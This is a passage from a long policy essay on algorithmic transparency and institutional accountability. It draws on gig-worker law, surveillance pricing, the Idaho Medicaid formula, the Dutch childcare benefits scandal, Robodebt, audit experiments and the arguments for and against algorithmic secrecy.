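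Workers' representatives can have an expert examine a planned change to the system, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the reasonable cost. This right covers only people with an employment relationship. Representatives of self-employed drivers can get details of the system only where those details concern the protection of personal data, although many drivers are self-employed on paper because the platform has classified them that way. The directive addresses this separately by presuming that drivers are employees if the platform controls their work, unless the platform can prove otherwise.

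Member states had to write these rules into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic have adopted parts of the rules. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*) counted eight countries that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. Trade unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*).

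The Court of Justice can fine countries that miss such deadlines, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistleblowers. But a directive doesn't bind private companies until a country puts it into national law, so a driver in Berlin can't yet use these rights against a platform. For now she must rely on data protection law, as the drivers in Amsterdam did.

Spain missed the deadline too, but has introduced a broader duty for ordinary employers. Under Royal Decree 723/2026, in force since 5 October, employers must tell each employee in writing if they use automated decision systems. If a system contributes to decisions on matters such as pay, hours, tasks or dismissal, the employer must also explain its criteria and operating rules. Rijo (2026), in *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*, explains that new staff must receive this information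 before they start, while existing staff have to ask for it and the employer then has 30 working days to reply. The first replies were due in November, so it is too early to judge their quality.

The decree gives information to individuals, so an employee who learns that the system rewards "availability" may not know whether colleagues have lost shifts because of it. It also generally covers only people whose employment relationship lasts more than four weeks. Companies can also stay outside such rules. Spain's Rider Law of 2021 confirmed that delivery riders were employees and set rules for algorithmic transparency, but Glovo, the largest delivery company, kept hiring them as self-employed contractors, EUobserver reports. Research described by Social Europe found that a platform had made cosmetic changes to its operations, and that no penalties had been enforced against it a year after the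 law took effect.

### Prices set from personal data

Consumer groups use the term surveillance pricing for charging people different prices based on data about them. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began studying companies that sell pricing tools. In January 2025 its staff described tools that could use a shopper's location, browsing history and mouse movements. The findings did not show how often shops used such tools to charge one customer more than another.

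Shoppers, like drivers, can investigate this by comparing what they are offered. In December 2025 Consumer Reports and Groundwork Collaborative published a test in which more than 400 volunteers looked up the same groceries in the same shops at the same time on Instacart, a delivery service. About three quarters of the items had more than one price, and the highest price for an item was up to 23% above the lowest. Instacart said the differences came from randomised price tests that did not use personal data, and it ended the tests later that month. The volunteers found the differences but, like Marta and Piet, could not confirm the reason for them.

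New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act took effect a month before that test came out. A business that uses a customer's personal data to set a price must display the words "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". The notice must appear on or near the price, according to the law firm Duane Morris. Insurers and regulated financial firms are exempt, as are some transport and delivery services that use location to price trips, according to Insurance Journal's *New York Law Requiring Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Goes Into Effect* (2025). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1,000 for each violation without proving harm to anyone, according to Fenwick's *Surveillance Pricing Under Scrutiny*.

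The National Retail Federation sued before the law took effect, arguing that the notice was misleading, too broad, and a violation of businesses' freedom of speech, TechSpot reports. A federal judge dismissed the case, finding the notice "factual and uncontroversial" and reasonably related to informing consumers about prices, according to Kelley Drye's *New York’s Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Law Takes Effect*.

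The notice is well timed, since shoppers see it before they pay. But everyone sees the same eleven words, so shoppers can't learn from them which data the seller used or whether they are paying more or less than other people. A shopper could respond by checking another shop or asking a friend to look up the same item, and she would learn more from the friend's price than from the notice.

There is little evidence on how the notice affects buyers or sellers. It could put shoppers off, which would give sellers a reason to stop using personal data. Or it could become so common that people ignore it, as they do cookie banners. Proskauer, another law firm, suggests that customers of food delivery apps may already have seen it, so some sellers may prefer displaying the notice to changing how they set prices. A useful study would compare sales and prices before and after the notice appeared, and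 check whether the people who had been paying most then paid less.

Lawmakers have acted without such a study. In June 2026 the New York state legislature passed a bill to ban surveillance pricing for certain products and services, which would have made New York the third state to do so, according to Law360's *NY Bill To Ban Surveillance Pricing Heads To Gov.'s Desk*. Clark (2026) reports in *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing* that in mid-November business groups were still urging the governor to veto it. On 12 November the New York City Council voted 44 to 5 for its own ban, a month after Seattle's became law. New York City's bill allows genuine discounts, such as loyalty programmes and lower prices for students, according to Smalley (2026) in *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide*.

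A ban would protect shoppers who never read notices, and they would not have to work out whether their browsing had raised a price. But someone would still have to detect violations, and a shopper who sees only one price can't.

### When knowledge gives people bargaining power

Comparing records does not make Marta's rent less urgent, and it may not raise her pay, even if it leads the company to offer everyone the same rate. For example, a company with nine drivers like Marta and one like Piet keeps 9 × €12 + €9 = €117 if it makes separate offers. If it has to choose a single rate, it keeps €90 by paying everyone €11, but €108 by paying €8 and losing Piet. It would therefore pay €8, so Marta would gain nothing and Piet would lose the work he had under separate offers.

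The result changes if all ten drivers refuse to work for less than €11. The company then keeps €90 if it agrees and nothing if it doesn't. Shared records help the drivers decide what to demand, but the drivers' power comes from refusing together, and they lose it if the company can easily replace them. Drivers in the Oxford study complained that Uber kept recruiting, and worried that turning down poorly paid trips would bring them fewer offers. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch they had accepted unsafe rides for fear that refusing would lower their ratings.

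Some workers can't afford to refuse. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a survey of about 1,000 delivery workers in Paris and Bordeaux, who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses. More than half had gone a whole day without a proper meal in the past year because they couldn't afford one. A minimum wage would help them more than an accurate account of how the app calculates their pay.

Information helps people more when they can leave. Some drivers in the Oxford study said that charts of their falling pay would help them decide whether to keep working for Uber. Grocery shoppers can leave more easily, because they can usually buy the same food elsewhere the same day. Instacart also had to consider customers who had read about its price tests in the news.

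Workers without alternatives can still use records to claim what the law entitles them to. A British court ruled in 2021 that Uber drivers' working time includes waiting for trips. Between 2020 and 2024, the drivers in the Oxford study earned £29.46 an hour by Uber's definition of working time, which leaves out waiting, but only £15.98 by the court's. Drivers claiming unpaid wages need the second figure. *FareShare* describes a tool that labour organisers use to estimate the wages drivers lost when a platform wrongly deactivated them. A Bologna court ruled in 2020 that Deliveroo's system had unlawfully cut riders' access to shifts after they missed work, even when they had been ill or on strike. That ruling also matters for organising, because riders who lose shifts for striking have less reason to strike again.

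Disclosure can help a company defend a low offer. One driver in the Oxford study learned what a passenger had paid and complained to Uber about his share. As he remembered it, Uber replied, "you saw the upfront price, you took it, that means you accept it". Drivers in Colorado now see the passenger's fare before they accept a ride, so a company there could argue that a driver who takes the ride has also accepted the company's cut.

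## When does disclosure make an institution answer for its decisions?

An institution can disclose how it treats people and carry on as before, as Uber did when the driver complained about his share of a fare. To answer for a decision, an institution has to give reasons that an outsider can test, reverse the decision if those reasons fail, and change its rule if the same fault affects other people. Hardly anyone can make a government department do this on their own, so people depend on courts, auditors, journalists, legislators and organised groups, which differ in what they can find out and what they can compel.

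### Idaho's trade secret

Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities, pays for care that lets about 3,600 adults with developmental disabilities in Idaho live at home or in the community instead of in an institution. A contractor assesses each person every year, and a spreadsheet uses the results to calculate a maximum budget for their care. In 2011 some of these budgets suddenly fell by 20 or 30%. Richard Eppink, a lawyer at the ACLU of Idaho, asked the state how it had calculated the new amounts. *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017) quotes his recollection of the reply: "we can't tell you that, it's a trade secret."

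The ACLU of Idaho's web page *K.W. v. Armstrong* dates the lawsuit to 18 January 2012. The judge soon issued a restraining order, and within eight weeks of the filing the state had agreed to a broader injunction. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Preliminary Injunction* required the state to give any participant, on request, the spreadsheet behind their budget, all its earlier versions and their own case file. Members of the public could also request the formula. The injunction also restored the plaintiffs' earlier services until the state could send them adequate notices and offer a fair hearing.

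The formula turned out to be addition and subtraction. For one plaintiff, it started with $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age, added $8,881.87 for her living situation, and made similar adjustments for her other needs. She could have checked every line without learning whether the amounts made sense. Her lawyers hired experts to find that out, at a cost of about $50,000.

The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes what the litigation uncovered. The state built the formula from 733 of 3,512 participants' records because the rest had missing data, identity numbers that matched nobody, or impossible entries such as a budget of $24 million. By the state's own estimates, the formula gave too little to 10 to 15% of participants, which meant hundreds of people. Staff used to review budgets on request and raised 62% of those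 they reviewed, but the state abolished this review. The state had never checked how many people received too little. When Eppink asked officials under oath how an assessment became a dollar amount, each named a colleague who was supposed to know.

In March 2016 the court held that the formula was so unreliable that it violated the participants' constitutional right to due process. It found the appeals process almost as bad. Reviewers could raise a budget only for "health and safety", which no rule defined, and did not tell people why their requests had failed. Participants could not use their own scored assessment booklets at a hearing, because the publisher held the copyright. About 39% of participants had no legal guardian, and a state employee who helped with appeals testified that none of her clients could manage an appeal alone. The court therefore ordered the state to ensure, before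 confirming a cut, that every participant had a competent person committed to helping them.

Getting the formula took less than two months, but proving it defective took four years, and the state still hasn't replaced it. In January 2017, the court approved a settlement under which the state aimed to have a new system within two years. The state chose a different assessment, which the ACLU of Idaho says about 20 other states already used, but its publisher refused to let participants see the manual. The court ruled for the participants, and the publisher stopped working with Idaho. In the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025), the judge found the state in contempt for missing a 2022 deadline and ordered it to pay the participants' lawyers for a year of monitoring. The Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview*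 (2026) describes the state as "back to square one".

Participants have done better than this history suggests, because the court protected them without waiting for a good formula. The Idaho Department of Health and Welfare's *About the KW Lawsuit* says that their budgets will stay at the highest level they have had since July 2011, and that Medicaid will pay a trained person to help them appeal. The ACLU's *Federal Court Rules Against Idaho Department of Health and Welfare* says that the injunction restored about $30 million a year in assistance.

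### Dutch parents without an accusation

Between 2012 and 2019 the Dutch tax office, which also pays childcare benefits, labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent. According to *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a House of Representatives inquiry, a parent who had left out a signature, or had paid slightly too little of the childcare cost themselves, could have to repay a whole year's benefit. Most debtors could ask for instalments that suited their income, but parents with the label had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, and the tax office could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes. When the government later checked a random sample, it found the label unjustified in 94% of cases, often because nobody had recorded a reason or told the parents what it was.

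A machine-learning model contributed to this by picking out risky applications for staff to check. One of its indicators was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, which the data protection authority found discriminatory in 2020. But much of the harm came from cruder methods. If investigators suspected a childcare agency of fraud, the tax office could stop payments to all the parents who used it. A 2016 internal memo proposed clearing a backlog of 7,000 requests by labelling everyone who owed more than €3,000 as malicious, without any check. These parents would have learned very little about why they were in debt from an explanation of the model.

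Most parents who went to court lost. The law did not require full repayment for small errors, but the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted the tax office's strict reading until October 2019. The parents' best evidence came from inside the tax office. The Belasting & Douane Museum's *The exhibition texts in English* credits the lawyer Eva González Pérez with using internal documents to expose the affair. The National Ombudsman reported in August 2017 on one group of 232 families and recommended compensation. A senior specialist at the tax office had made the same recommendation in a memo five months earlier, but managers had rejected it. Parliament did not get the full memo until late 2020.

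In June 2019 the responsible minister finally saw how weak the case against these families was, because journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws and a few persistent members of parliament had asked questions. By Christmas, 280 of the 287 parents then in the group had received compensation. That same month some parents got the files they had been demanding. NL Times' *Anger over blacked-out dossiers sent to tax office profiling victims* (2019) reports that about 30 had protested at the tax office in Rotterdam and officials had blacked out large parts of the first files they released. According to Dutch News' *Tax office fraud scandal families are sent blacked-out files of ‘evidence’* (2019), some 300 families had repaid thousands of euros without knowing what they had supposedly done wrong.

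Unlike the parents, the inquiry could demand documents and question ministers under oath. It reported in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

Publicity had also helped cause the scandal. In 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected Dutch benefits at false addresses, and politicians demanded a harder line. The House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a second inquiry, concluded that members of parliament and journalists had pushed for the tough policy. They had seen figures on fraud but almost nothing on innocent families, so their pressure led the tax office to treat those families worse.

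Assessments differ on how well the Dutch system corrected itself. The Council of Europe's *Venice Commission Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens in the Netherlands* (2021) called the failings serious and systemic but said that the mechanisms of the rule of law had eventually worked. The second inquiry was less satisfied and warned that the same thing could happen again. The parents' files support the inquiry's view. Werkgroep Toeslagenadvocaten (2025), a working group of the parents' lawyers, cites Legal Aid Board figures showing that the file was not in order at the start of 80% of compensation cases and remained incomplete in more than 40%. Universiteit Leiden's *Parents in Dutch child benefits affair penalised again* (2026) reports that the tax office was still refusing to release documents explaining why parents got the label, although, as RTL Nieuws points out, parents have a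 legal right to the complete file.

### Robodebt and the missing legal advice

The Australian scheme that critics named Robodebt used simple arithmetic to spread people's yearly income evenly across fortnights. Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in six months of work, loses the job, and truthfully reports no income while claiming benefits for the next six. Averaged over 26 fortnights, the income is A$1,000 per fortnight, so the student appears to have hidden A$1,000 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefits. The government then expected the student to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

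When Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved a settlement in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia* in 2021, he found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it.

Officials knew of the legal problem before the scheme began. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in 2023, found that government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with social security law. But the proposal sent to ministers in early 2015 treated new legislation as unnecessary. An outside law firm gave similar advice in 2018, and the department left it in draft.

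By early 2017, newspapers had explained how the calculation worked, and volunteers in a campaign called #NotMyDebt were collecting people's stories. That year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in several cases that an average could not by itself prove a debt. The government did not appeal. Rulings at this level bound nobody else and were generally unpublished, so the government could accept its losses to the few people who appealed and keep using the method on everyone else. The royal commission also found that officials had misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated in 2017.

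The scheme ended after Victoria Legal Aid took the matter to the Federal Court for clients including Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had seized. The government dropped her debt, but she continued with the case, and in November 2019, five years after the first warning, the government conceded that the debt had never been lawful. The public learned about most of the legal advice only from the royal commission, which could compel witnesses and documents. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay victims A$475 million on top of the earlier settlement, in response to a claim based on what the commission had uncovered.

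Publishing the source code would have made almost no difference. A register of algorithms could have described the averaging accurately and still left out the only fact the government could not risk admitting. In Idaho the decisive evidence was in the data behind the formula, and in the Netherlands it was in memos and case files. A disclosure rule that covers only the model would have missed the decisive evidence in all three countries.

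### Restaurants, clinics and elections

Scandals are a biased sample because they leave out institutions that quietly corrected themselves and secrets that never came out. Field experiments and comparisons between places avoid this problem, but most of them concern public services and elections, not software.

The hygiene grades of Los Angeles restaurants have long been the favourite example of disclosure that works. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie (2003) used differences in when cities within the county adopted the grade cards to measure their effects. Inspection scores rose by roughly 5%, customers began to respond to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California.

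Later evidence does not support the claim that the grades reduced illness. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had struck southern California shortly before the grades were introduced. Illness would therefore have fallen anyway, and it fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading. Restaurants may still have become cleaner, but higher scores would not prove it, because inspectors decide the scores and may hesitate to give a restaurant 89 points when 90 would earn it an A.

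In *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), a study of more than 700,000 restaurant inspections in ten American jurisdictions, Daniel Ho had already documented how grades lose their meaning. In San Diego nearly every restaurant had an A. In New York City a good score barely predicted how clean the same restaurant would be at its next inspection, and the grades had no visible effect on illness. They also drew inspectors away from worse hazards, because restaurants that disputed a grade got another visit.

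Two trials in Uganda tested whether patients can improve a clinic by monitoring it. *Power to the People* (Björkman and Svensson 2009) studied 50 rural clinics. In half of the communities, local organisations showed residents a report card comparing their clinic with others, then helped residents and staff agree on improvements. After a year, outpatient visits were about 20% higher than in the other communities, and deaths of children under five were about a third lower. A follow-up with Damien de Walque (2017) found that the improvements had lasted. In the second trial, communities held the meetings without the report card, which had no effect on care or health. Residents without the figures tended to ask the government for more money, while those who had them challenged the staff about things the clinic could change itself.

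Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2019) then ran a much larger trial of the same model, with 376 clinics and more than 14,000 households. In *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability*, they report that treatment and patient satisfaction improved modestly, but clinic use and child deaths did not change. They found no sign that patients had monitored staff more closely, so something else must explain the improvement.

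The larger trial deserves more weight, since chance can strongly affect a result from 50 clinics. Child mortality in Uganda had also fallen considerably between the two studies, which left less for any programme to improve. In both trials, residents could complain about the staff and shame them but could not dismiss them, and health workers cannot hand out medicines that the government has not delivered.

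Voters can dismiss the people they monitor, yet information often doesn't change whether or how they vote either. Research teams in the Metaketa I project planned seven coordinated trials in six countries, six of which went ahead. Shortly before elections, they told people how well their politicians had performed. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019) pooled the results in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*. Neither good nor bad news had a detectable effect on turnout or on support for the incumbent, and the estimates were close to zero. In the Brazilian trial, people said in a survey that they would punish a mayor whose accounts the auditors had rejected, but they did not vote any differently when they learned this about their own mayor.

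An earlier Brazilian study had found the opposite. The federal government audited municipalities chosen by lottery, and released some reports before the 2004 elections and others afterwards. Ferraz and Finan (2008), in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, estimate that a report with two violations lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by about 7 percentage points, and by more in places with a local radio station. A radio station reaches a whole town, so listeners know that their neighbours have heard the same news, and the mayor's rivals can build a campaign on it. The Metaketa teams mostly delivered information to one person or village at a time, and much of it wasn't very surprising.

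Audits can also reduce corruption without relying on voters. *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) found that corruption was 8% lower in Brazilian municipalities that had been audited before, and attributed most of the reduction to officials' fear of legal and other consequences outside elections. *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) compared government audits with monitoring by villagers in an experiment on road-building in more than 600 Indonesian villages. The usual chance of a government audit was 4%, and telling villages that an audit was certain reduced missing spending by 8 percentage points. Inviting more villagers to the meetings where officials accounted for the money had little effect on average.

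### Four conditions

These results are easier to reconcile if disclosure is only one of several conditions needed for an institution to respond. The first is a measure that people can compare between institutions or with a standard. Ugandan residents with a report card could see that their clinic was worse than others. In San Diego, so many restaurants had an A that the grades didn't help diners compare them.

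Someone must also have the power and a motive to use the measure. Indonesian auditors had both, while Ugandan patients had a motive but not much power. Dutch members of parliament had the power, but until 2019 most used it to demand more action against fraud.

Even a powerful critic needs a way to get a remedy, such as a court that can reverse the decision. Idaho's participants had a court that would consider their objections, whereas the Dutch parents' court would not consider whether their punishment was excessive.

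Finally, the institution has to lose more by ignoring the problem than by fixing it. For more than two years, this condition was missing for Robodebt's victims. They could get their debts overturned at the tribunal, but each loss cost the government only one debt, while stopping the scheme would have cost it hundreds of millions of dollars. Amato's case changed this because a Federal Court judgment would have applied to everyone.

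| Case | Comparable measure | Actor with power and motive | Route to a remedy | Cost of ignoring the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2012–16 | Yes: last year's budget, and the share that staff raised on review | Federal court, at the request of the ACLU | Injunction for all participants | High: the cuts stopped |
| Dutch benefits, before 2019 | Only on fraud and money recovered | Few in parliament wanted to act | Courts upheld full repayment | Low |
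| Robodebt, before 2019 | Yes: actual fortnightly pay | Tribunal members, one case at a time | Yes, for people who appealed | Low: one debt per loss |
| New York restaurant grades | Weak: scores predicted little | Diners | Eat elsewhere | Uncertain |
| Uganda, larger trial | Yes: report card | Patients had little power | Local agreement with staff | Low |

These conditions are inferred from a few cases whose outcomes were already known, and no experiment has varied them one at a time. In Idaho, meeting them was enough to stop a harmful system but did not produce a good one. The state paid some lawyers' fees for contempt, whereas building a working formula would take years of effort and perhaps larger budgets.

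### What an auditor needs to see

Auditors can measure how a system behaves when the people affected by it can't. The quality of the measurement depends on what the auditors can examine. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors should have at least black-box access, meaning they can submit inputs they choose and record the outputs. The developer doesn't have to reveal its code or data, the same test works on different models, and the auditor can try cases that haven't happened yet. The results are also clearly attributable to the system, whereas a developer can dispute what a line of code was meant to do.

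Cen and Alur compare an audit to a statistical test, and the comparison shows how much depends on who has to prove what. Suppose a state promises that its budget formula gives too little to no more than 5% of people. An auditor checks 100 budgets chosen at random. If 12 are too low, the state's promise is hard to believe, because a formula that fails 5% of people would produce so many with a probability of only

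P(X ≥ 12), given n = 100 and p = 0.05, ≈ 0.004.

When the evidence is thin, the law's presumption decides which side loses. Suppose the auditor finds only three failures. If the law presumes that the formula is sound, the state passes easily. If the law presumes that it is unsound, the state has to show that the true failure rate is below 5%. Three failures don't prove that, because a formula with a true rate of exactly 5% would produce three or fewer in about 26% of such samples. The state would have to pay for a larger sample.

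Black-box access can lead companies to improve their systems even without legal force. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published error rates for three companies' programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The programs did worst on women with darker skin. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini tested the companies again and found that errors for this group had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which were not in the first audit, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. The three companies in the first audit were competing for customers who could now compare their error rates, so they risked losing business if they ignored the results.

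A welfare department has no competitors, and queries alone would have exposed only part of what went wrong in the three scandals. An auditor who typed a few irregular incomes into the Robodebt calculation would have found the fault within an hour, but not the legal warnings. In Idaho, queries would have shown how many dollars each answer was worth, but not that the state had discarded most of its records. Queries to the Dutch model could have shown that citizenship affected the score, but would not have uncovered the memo about the €3,000 limit. Cen and Alur accept that black-box tests cannot establish a developer's intentions or whether it followed good practice, and may not provide what someone needs for a legal claim. In the public sector, then, auditors also need the data behind the model, the record of appeals, and access to internal correspondence. Courts and parliamentary inquiries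 can already demand this kind of evidence, but they generally do so after the harm has occurred.

Who chooses the auditor matters as much as how much access the auditor has. Cen and Alur distinguish external auditors, whom the organisation hires, from third-party auditors such as regulators, journalists and charities. New York City's hiring law relies on external auditors, so employers choose and pay the people who test their tools. Evidence from Brazil and Indonesia suggests that auditing by lottery would be more promising. An agency that cannot predict when an auditor will come has a reason to behave well, and the government can afford the audits because it only has to audit a sample.

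### Proposals for "meaningful transparency"

For AI systems that cities and other public bodies use on residents, Murray-Rust and colleagues propose that transparency is meaningful if it relates to people's lived experience, if people can act on it, and if the institution has the technical means to produce it. They draw on the accounting scholar David Heald's distinction between nominal and effective transparency. Transparency is nominal when an organisation has released information, a test the blacked-out Dutch files barely met, and effective when somebody can process and use that information.

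Murray-Rust and colleagues understand action more broadly than an individual appeal. It extends to how an authority buys and introduces a system, and it includes people realising that they belong to a group the system treats badly. That realisation would have helped the Dutch parents, most of whom had dual nationality, because each received a demand that looked like a private matter between one family and the tax office. Murray-Rust and colleagues also prefer information to arrive soon after a decision, since the damage grows with delay. They discuss an earlier definition by Cobbe and colleagues (2021), under which information should be accurate, proportionate and comprehensible to whichever body has to judge the institution.

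These proposals mainly improve the transparency measure and help the people who might use it. They do less to make an institution respond, because an authority can publish relevant, timely and usable information and then wait for people to give up. Murray-Rust and colleagues themselves quote the sociologist Amitai Etzioni: "transparency has limited consequences when the choice is nil". This applies to people who depend on a benefit, because they have no other office to apply to.

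A duty to follow up successful appeals would supply some of the missing pressure. An agency would have to publish how many decisions from each system people had challenged and how many of those challenges had succeeded. If a tribunal rejected the method behind a decision, the agency would have to either appeal or stop using that method in all cases. Agencies would object that one tribunal member can be wrong, but they could contest such errors on appeal. In Australia, such a rule would have forced the government in 2017 either to stop averaging incomes or to defend the practice in open court. Its own lawyers had warned in 2014 that the practice was inconsistent with social security law.

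## When is secrecy justified?

If a tax office published how it chooses which returns to audit, evaders would know how to avoid an audit. Some secrecy therefore protects the public as well as the institution. Institutions also withhold information to protect trade secrets or other people's privacy, and some philosophers worry that constant scrutiny damages professional judgement. Each of these arguments supports withholding some kinds of information much more strongly than others, so whether secrecy is justified depends largely on what an institution wants to withhold and from whom.

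### Gaming the system

People who know a system's criteria may change the features it measures without changing the quality those features are meant to indicate. Computer scientists study this as strategic classification. Suppose a lender's model favours applicants with a paid email address because such people have repaid more often in the past. The address costs €50 and doesn't affect anyone's ability to repay. A loan is worth €400 to each applicant, so once the lender publishes the rule, an applicant without a paid address gains €350 by buying one. Applicants could also become safer borrowers by repaying other debts, but that would cost €3,000 (ignoring the benefit of owing less), and nobody would do it to gain €400.

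Suppose a lender approves a group of applicants if at least 80% of its members would repay. Of 1,000 applicants, 200 have a paid email address, and 90% of them would repay, compared with 70% of the other 800. While the lender keeps its use of email addresses secret, it approves the 200, and 180 of them repay. After it publishes the rule, the other 800 spend a total of €40,000 on paid addresses. All 1,000 applicants now look the same to the lender, and 74% of them would repay, so it has to refuse everyone or find a better rule.

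That loss is real, but publication also reveals that the secret rule had excluded 560 people because of their email addresses, even though they would have repaid. A rule based on debt would be much safer to publish. Few people would repay €3,000 of debt just to get the loan, and those who did would be more likely to repay the loan too.

Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, argue that institutions raise the gaming objection far more often than it holds. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (Cofone and Strandburg, 2026) gives four conditions for harmful gaming: the measure must be an imperfect stand-in for what the institution cares about, people must be able to change it, changing it must be worthwhile for them, and the change must not affect their real eligibility. The email address meets all four conditions. Debt fails the last two, because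 repaying it costs too much and makes the applicant a better risk. Age fails the second, because nobody can change it.

It also matters how much the lender reveals. If p is the chance that a paid address will get an applicant the loan, buying one is worthwhile only if

p × €400 > €50, or p > 0.125.

An applicant who knows only that the lender considers "contact details" may well think the chance is lower than that. If the model required ten such changes at €50 each, gaming it would cost more than the loan is worth. Cofone and Strandburg therefore expect complex models to be hard to game, even when some of their inputs are easy to change.

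An imaginary parole model shows which facts people cannot exploit. The parole board wants to know whether a prisoner will commit a violent crime, but the model predicts rearrest, using prior arrests, employment, gang membership and behaviour in prison. The board can safely publish that the model predicts rearrest, since no prisoner can change that. The public could then object that the police arrest some innocent people because of where they live. The board can also show prisoners their own records, because prisoners are very unlikely to be able to hack the databases. By the same reasoning, a lender can show a loan applicant the £9,000 of debt on her file without giving her anything to exploit.

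Both articles rely mainly on reasoning about incentives, and field evidence on how often people game these systems is scarce. The 2026 article cites a study by Möhlmann and colleagues (2021), in which Uber drivers formed coalitions through online forums and learned enough by comparing notes to game the company's system despite its secrecy. Uber found some of the loopholes and kept changing the system to close them. The article also cites a theoretical paper, *Algorithmic Transparency with Strategic Users* (2022), which found that publishing an algorithm can make it more accurate even when gaming takes little effort.

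The Uber drivers might have described their coalitions as bargaining. *Strategic Evaluation* (2023) points out that calling such responses "gaming" or "honest effort" is a moral judgement. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of job applicants who change their names to avoid a bias that a hiring model learned from past decisions. These applicants are gaming the model, but they are also correcting its mistake. Secrecy can also favour people with money. In *From threat to opportunity*, Sax and Wang (2025) examine a business model that offers gaming as a service and describe it as essentially a pay-to-win feature.

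The gaming objection is most convincing when an institution is looking for people who are trying to avoid detection. The American tax authority keeps its formula for selecting returns secret and does not tell taxpayers their scores. If it announced that it audits mainly restaurants, dentists could cheat with less risk of being caught. Even in such cases, some signs are hard to change. A drug smuggler may pay cash for a last-minute flight because a card payment weeks earlier would leave a trail, so he might keep doing it after learning that the police look for it. An agency can also choose some of its audits at random and say so, because knowing this doesn't help anyone avoid selection. The police can keep tonight's checkpoints secret but publish last year's, which would show whether they had concentrated on particular neighbourhoods.

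### Trade secrets and other people's data

A company that spends years developing a scoring model may need secrecy to recover its investment, and fewer companies would pay to develop good models if rivals could copy them immediately. Cofone and Strandburg accept this argument for some products that companies sell ready-made, but find it weak for much of government. An agency that builds its own tool, as Idaho did with its "trade secret" budget formula, has no competitors. When an agency commissions a tool instead, the contract price can cover development.

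Trade secrecy also normally has limits, because competitors may take a product apart or invent it independently. These limits have little effect on decision systems, because their outputs are spread among thousands of people who each see only one, and the data needed to build a rival system may exist only in the company's own files. The company may have collected those data cheaply during other business, so secrecy can protect the system for much longer than the investment justifies. If buyers can't judge a system's quality, secrecy may also reward companies for developing bad ones.

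When Consumers Union, an American consumer organisation, tried to obtain the scoring models of AIG, State Farm and two other insurers, the insurers won by claiming trade secrecy and arguing that confidentiality served the public interest.

Privacy justifies a lender in keeping its loan files from the public, but not in keeping an applicant from seeing her own file. Privacy and transparency are harder to reconcile when people want to compare their treatment with other people's, as the Vienna court's expert wanted CK to be able to do. An institution can remove names or publish only totals, although in a small town even a total may identify someone.

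### Different information for different people

Cofone and Strandburg recommend deciding separately what to disclose to the people a system judges, to the public and to competitors. For the lender with the email rule, that might look like this:

| Information | Main risk of publishing it | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant's own record | Exposes her private data | The applicant and anyone acting for her |
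| What the model predicts, and how often it is wrong | Very little | Everyone |
| That debt and income count | Very little, since most people would guess it | Everyone |
| That a paid email address counts | Gaming | A regulator, which could ask the lender to justify the rule |
| The full formula | Copying and gaming | A regulator or court, in confidence |
| Other borrowers' files | Exposes their private data | An auditor, in confidence |

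Private review by a regulator can't always replace disclosure to the applicant. In the United States, if an applicant's email address were a principal reason for refusing her credit, the lender would have to tell her, even if that helped people game the system. In the European Union, an authority or court may review a trade secret privately, and the applicant may have to trust its judgment.

Cryptography can reduce the amount of trust required. In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll and colleagues argued that publishing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an institution to account, and proposed that it prove it had followed a fixed rule. For a lender, the procedure would work roughly as follows:

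1. Before deciding any applications, the lender publishes a cryptographic commitment to its rule. This is a string of characters that works like a sealed envelope: nobody can read the rule from it, and the lender can't replace the rule later without detection.
2. The lender makes a decision and sends the applicant a zero-knowledge proof with it. This proof shows that the committed rule produces this result from her data, without revealing the rule.
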